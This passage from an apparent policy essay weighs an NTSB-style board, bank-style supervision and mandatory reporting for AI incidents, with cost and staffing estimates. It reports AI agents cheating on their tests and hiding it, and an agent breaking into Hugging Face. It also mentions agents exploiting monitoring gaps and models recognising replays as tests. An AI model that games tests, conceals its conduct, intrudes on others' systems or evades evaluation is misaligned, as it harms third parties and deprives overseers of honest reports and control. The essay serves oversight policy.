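Unlike a plane crash, which is hard to hide, an AI agent's misbehaviour can go unnoticed in a company's records for months, and the company may be the only one that could find it. A duty to report incidents would therefore not be enough for an AI investigation board. Developers would also need to keep complete transcripts and search them.

Publishing findings is also riskier for AI incidents than for aviation accidents. When the NTSB reports a faulty part, every airline can replace it. An explanation of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker exploit the gap, and perhaps also a later AI agent that found it while working. The facts that best explain a model's behaviour may also be the training methods that competitors most want to copy. A board could publish its conclusions and give the details only to developers that need to fix the same problem, but the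 public would then have to trust the board more than it has to trust the NTSB.

Unlike wreckage in a hangar, the evidence itself may be dangerous. A board that took a copy of OpenAI's research model would be storing a model that had attacked real companies and that thieves might want. The board could instead order OpenAI to preserve the model and run the board's tests on OpenAI's servers.

AI investigators can come close to rerunning an incident many times with one thing changed, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. Air crash investigators can't do this with a flight. A board with the power to order replays could therefore learn more about causes than they usually can, provided the model didn't recognise the replay as a test.

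AI incidents also need faster investigations than air accidents do. An NTSB investigation often takes one to two years, which is acceptable because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary findings within about a month, and that part of its schedule is probably worth copying. METR and Redwood published their account of the Hugging Face attack four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI.

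The NTSB also hands over the lead of an investigation when a crash turns out to be a deliberate crime. It isn't obvious how to apply that rule to an AI agent that knowingly breaks into another company, since the incident is partly a malfunction and partly an intrusion. The police would look for a guilty person and might not find one, while the safety lesson would be in how the agent's developer had trained and contained the model.

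#### Bank supervision

Unlike accident investigators, embedded evaluators are supposed to be in place before something goes wrong. In the September commitment that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei compared these evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that METR could not check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank. The objection is correct about power, because US bank examiners have a legal right to examine a bank's affairs and the bank can't make them leave.

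The comparison with bank examiners still suggests one design for a law, a permanent team with a statutory right of access, whereas the NTSB suggests a separate body for serious incidents. But bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so if a government copied this model exactly, the public might learn less than it does from METR now, even though the evaluators would have more authority than METR has.

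### Painter's testimony and proposals for mandatory reporting

Chris Painter testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. He said policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had seen AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of what he described came from METR's investigation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests and hide it.

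Painter asked for more public disclosure about incidents and about what frontier models can do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Disclosure is a more modest goal than an investigation board, since a company could publish a full account of an incident without letting anyone check it. But outsiders would at least know which incidents to ask about.

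The hearing also showed how much Congress depended on voluntary access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Without METR's work, the senators would have had to rely mostly on what the two companies had published. METR could tell them about the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI had given it access.

Hawley had already opened his own inquiry. He sent Altman 16 questions, due by 1 October, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. CyberScoop reports that he also asked for internal communications and criticised OpenAI for not giving the outside investigators more details and resources. Congress can issue subpoenas, so an inquiry like this could in principle get records that METR was refused, though it would still need people who could interpret them.

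Other witnesses and groups proposed stronger measures:

- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, together with stronger monitoring during training and testing.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would then have to pay even if nobody could prove that it had been careless.
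- A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, demanded mandatory and independent audits, with more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to an article on Ted Lieu's office website.

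Incident reporting has to come before either strict liability or the power to shut down a model, and it was weak in 2026. Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it may also give the company a reason to keep quiet about an incident that no victim has noticed. The power to shut down a model is useful only if officials know there is a problem. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. The think tank CNAS (2026) had raised the same concern in July, quoting an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

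In September, IAPP thought the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. Congress might weaken the state laws, since one version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The coalition asked Congress to set minimum requirements and let states add to them.

State lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener wrote SB 53 and Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, so their appeal suggests they did not expect those laws to be enough.

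### The case against compulsion

Voluntary access can start within days. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI eight days after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the same month, but the first compulsory audits are not due until 2028. METR and Redwood's voluntary access also went deeper than any American law requires. Their long report on OpenAI's agents is public, whereas California's officials receive confidential summaries.

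Compulsory audits could also become a box-ticking exercise, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Financial auditors can check accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to record a sale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, points out that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. If a law required audits without such standards, auditors would be tempted to check what is easy, such as whether a signed policy exists. The company could then advertise a clean result even though the auditors had learned little about its agents.

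The Forum prefers assessments that developers arrange at the times and depths they think will be most informative. It divides them into assessments that confirm the developer's own work, those that test the model by independent methods, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. This flexibility is sensible for a company that wants to find its problems, but it also lets a company that doesn't want to find them choose when and how deeply it is assessed.

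The risk of leaks is a more serious objection for some kinds of information than for others. A regulator that collected the details of every developer's monitoring would be an attractive target for hackers. But a law could require access on the company's premises, as in the voluntary work of 2026, without making the company send copies anywhere.

The loss of candour may be the hardest problem to avoid. Employees speak more freely to an invited researcher than to someone who might get their employer fined. OpenAI's disclosures already have legal consequences. Liu reports that, the day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A company that saw this might well publish less about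 its next incident.

Aviation has dealt with this partly by protecting people who report. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise them for it. An AI law could similarly keep an investigator's conclusions out of damages claims but let victims sue using other evidence. That would conflict with some senators' wish to make developers pay, but separate bodies can pursue the two aims, as they do in aviation.

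The objections are strongest against a detailed audit law written before anyone knows how to audit these systems. They are much weaker against a duty to preserve transcripts, report serious incidents (including ones that injured nobody) and admit a qualified investigator after the worst of them, because these duties would not require a settled test of whether a model is safe. They would add little work for a company that already invites METR in, but a company that invites nobody could no longer investigate itself in private. Companies might cut their voluntary access down to the legal minimum, so lawmakers would have to avoid treating that minimum as all that good practice requires.

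### Whether there are enough evaluators

The Hugging Face investigation gives a rough idea of the cost. If the three investigators worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, and each costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, their 12 person-weeks cost about $92,000. The free computing used for AI analysis was worth about $400,000, more than four-fifths of the total of roughly $500,000.

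At that price, the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August would pay for over 140 similar investigations. However, METR also has to fund its capability tests, risk assessments and other research from this money, which donors may provide over several years. The sum is still large for the field. It is about half of the NTSB's recent annual budget of around $140 million, which supports about 400 staff.

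Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. The 140 investigations would need nearly 1,700 person-weeks, or more than 35 investigators working for a year. Continuous work requires even more staff per company. METR has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic, and the same arrangement at Google, Meta and OpenAI would bring the total to 24. Its November assessment of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Assessing that question at four companies every quarter would occupy about ten people full time.

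Evidence on how hard it is for METR to hire is mixed. Gyges argues that METR does not have enough staff to check Anthropic. But METR reported in June that strong interest from candidates had helped it hire researchers, including some from top PhD programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. Attracting applicants is probably easier than finding people who can investigate a frontier developer without close supervision. The developers want the same people and pay more. New researchers also can't learn this work from public materials alone, because much of the evidence is confidential.

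Evaluators outside the companies have less time and computing power than their budgets would suggest. Axios reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before release, often through a single connection that had usage limits and was shared with other testers. Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, several times as much as the Hugging Face investigation.

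Politics could further reduce the supply of evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, whose donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. If a government decided which organisations could do compulsory audits, it might exclude some of the few with experience. Accenture and other large firms could supply more people, but most of those people would have to learn the subject first.

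A compulsory scheme that covered every incident would therefore overwhelm the present evaluators, but they could handle one that required companies to log incidents and sent outside investigators only to the most serious few each year. The free computing in the Hugging Face case also suggests a way to divide the costs. Computing is the largest cost, and the developer already has the computers and the transcripts, so a law could require it to provide the computing while public or pooled funds paid the investigators.
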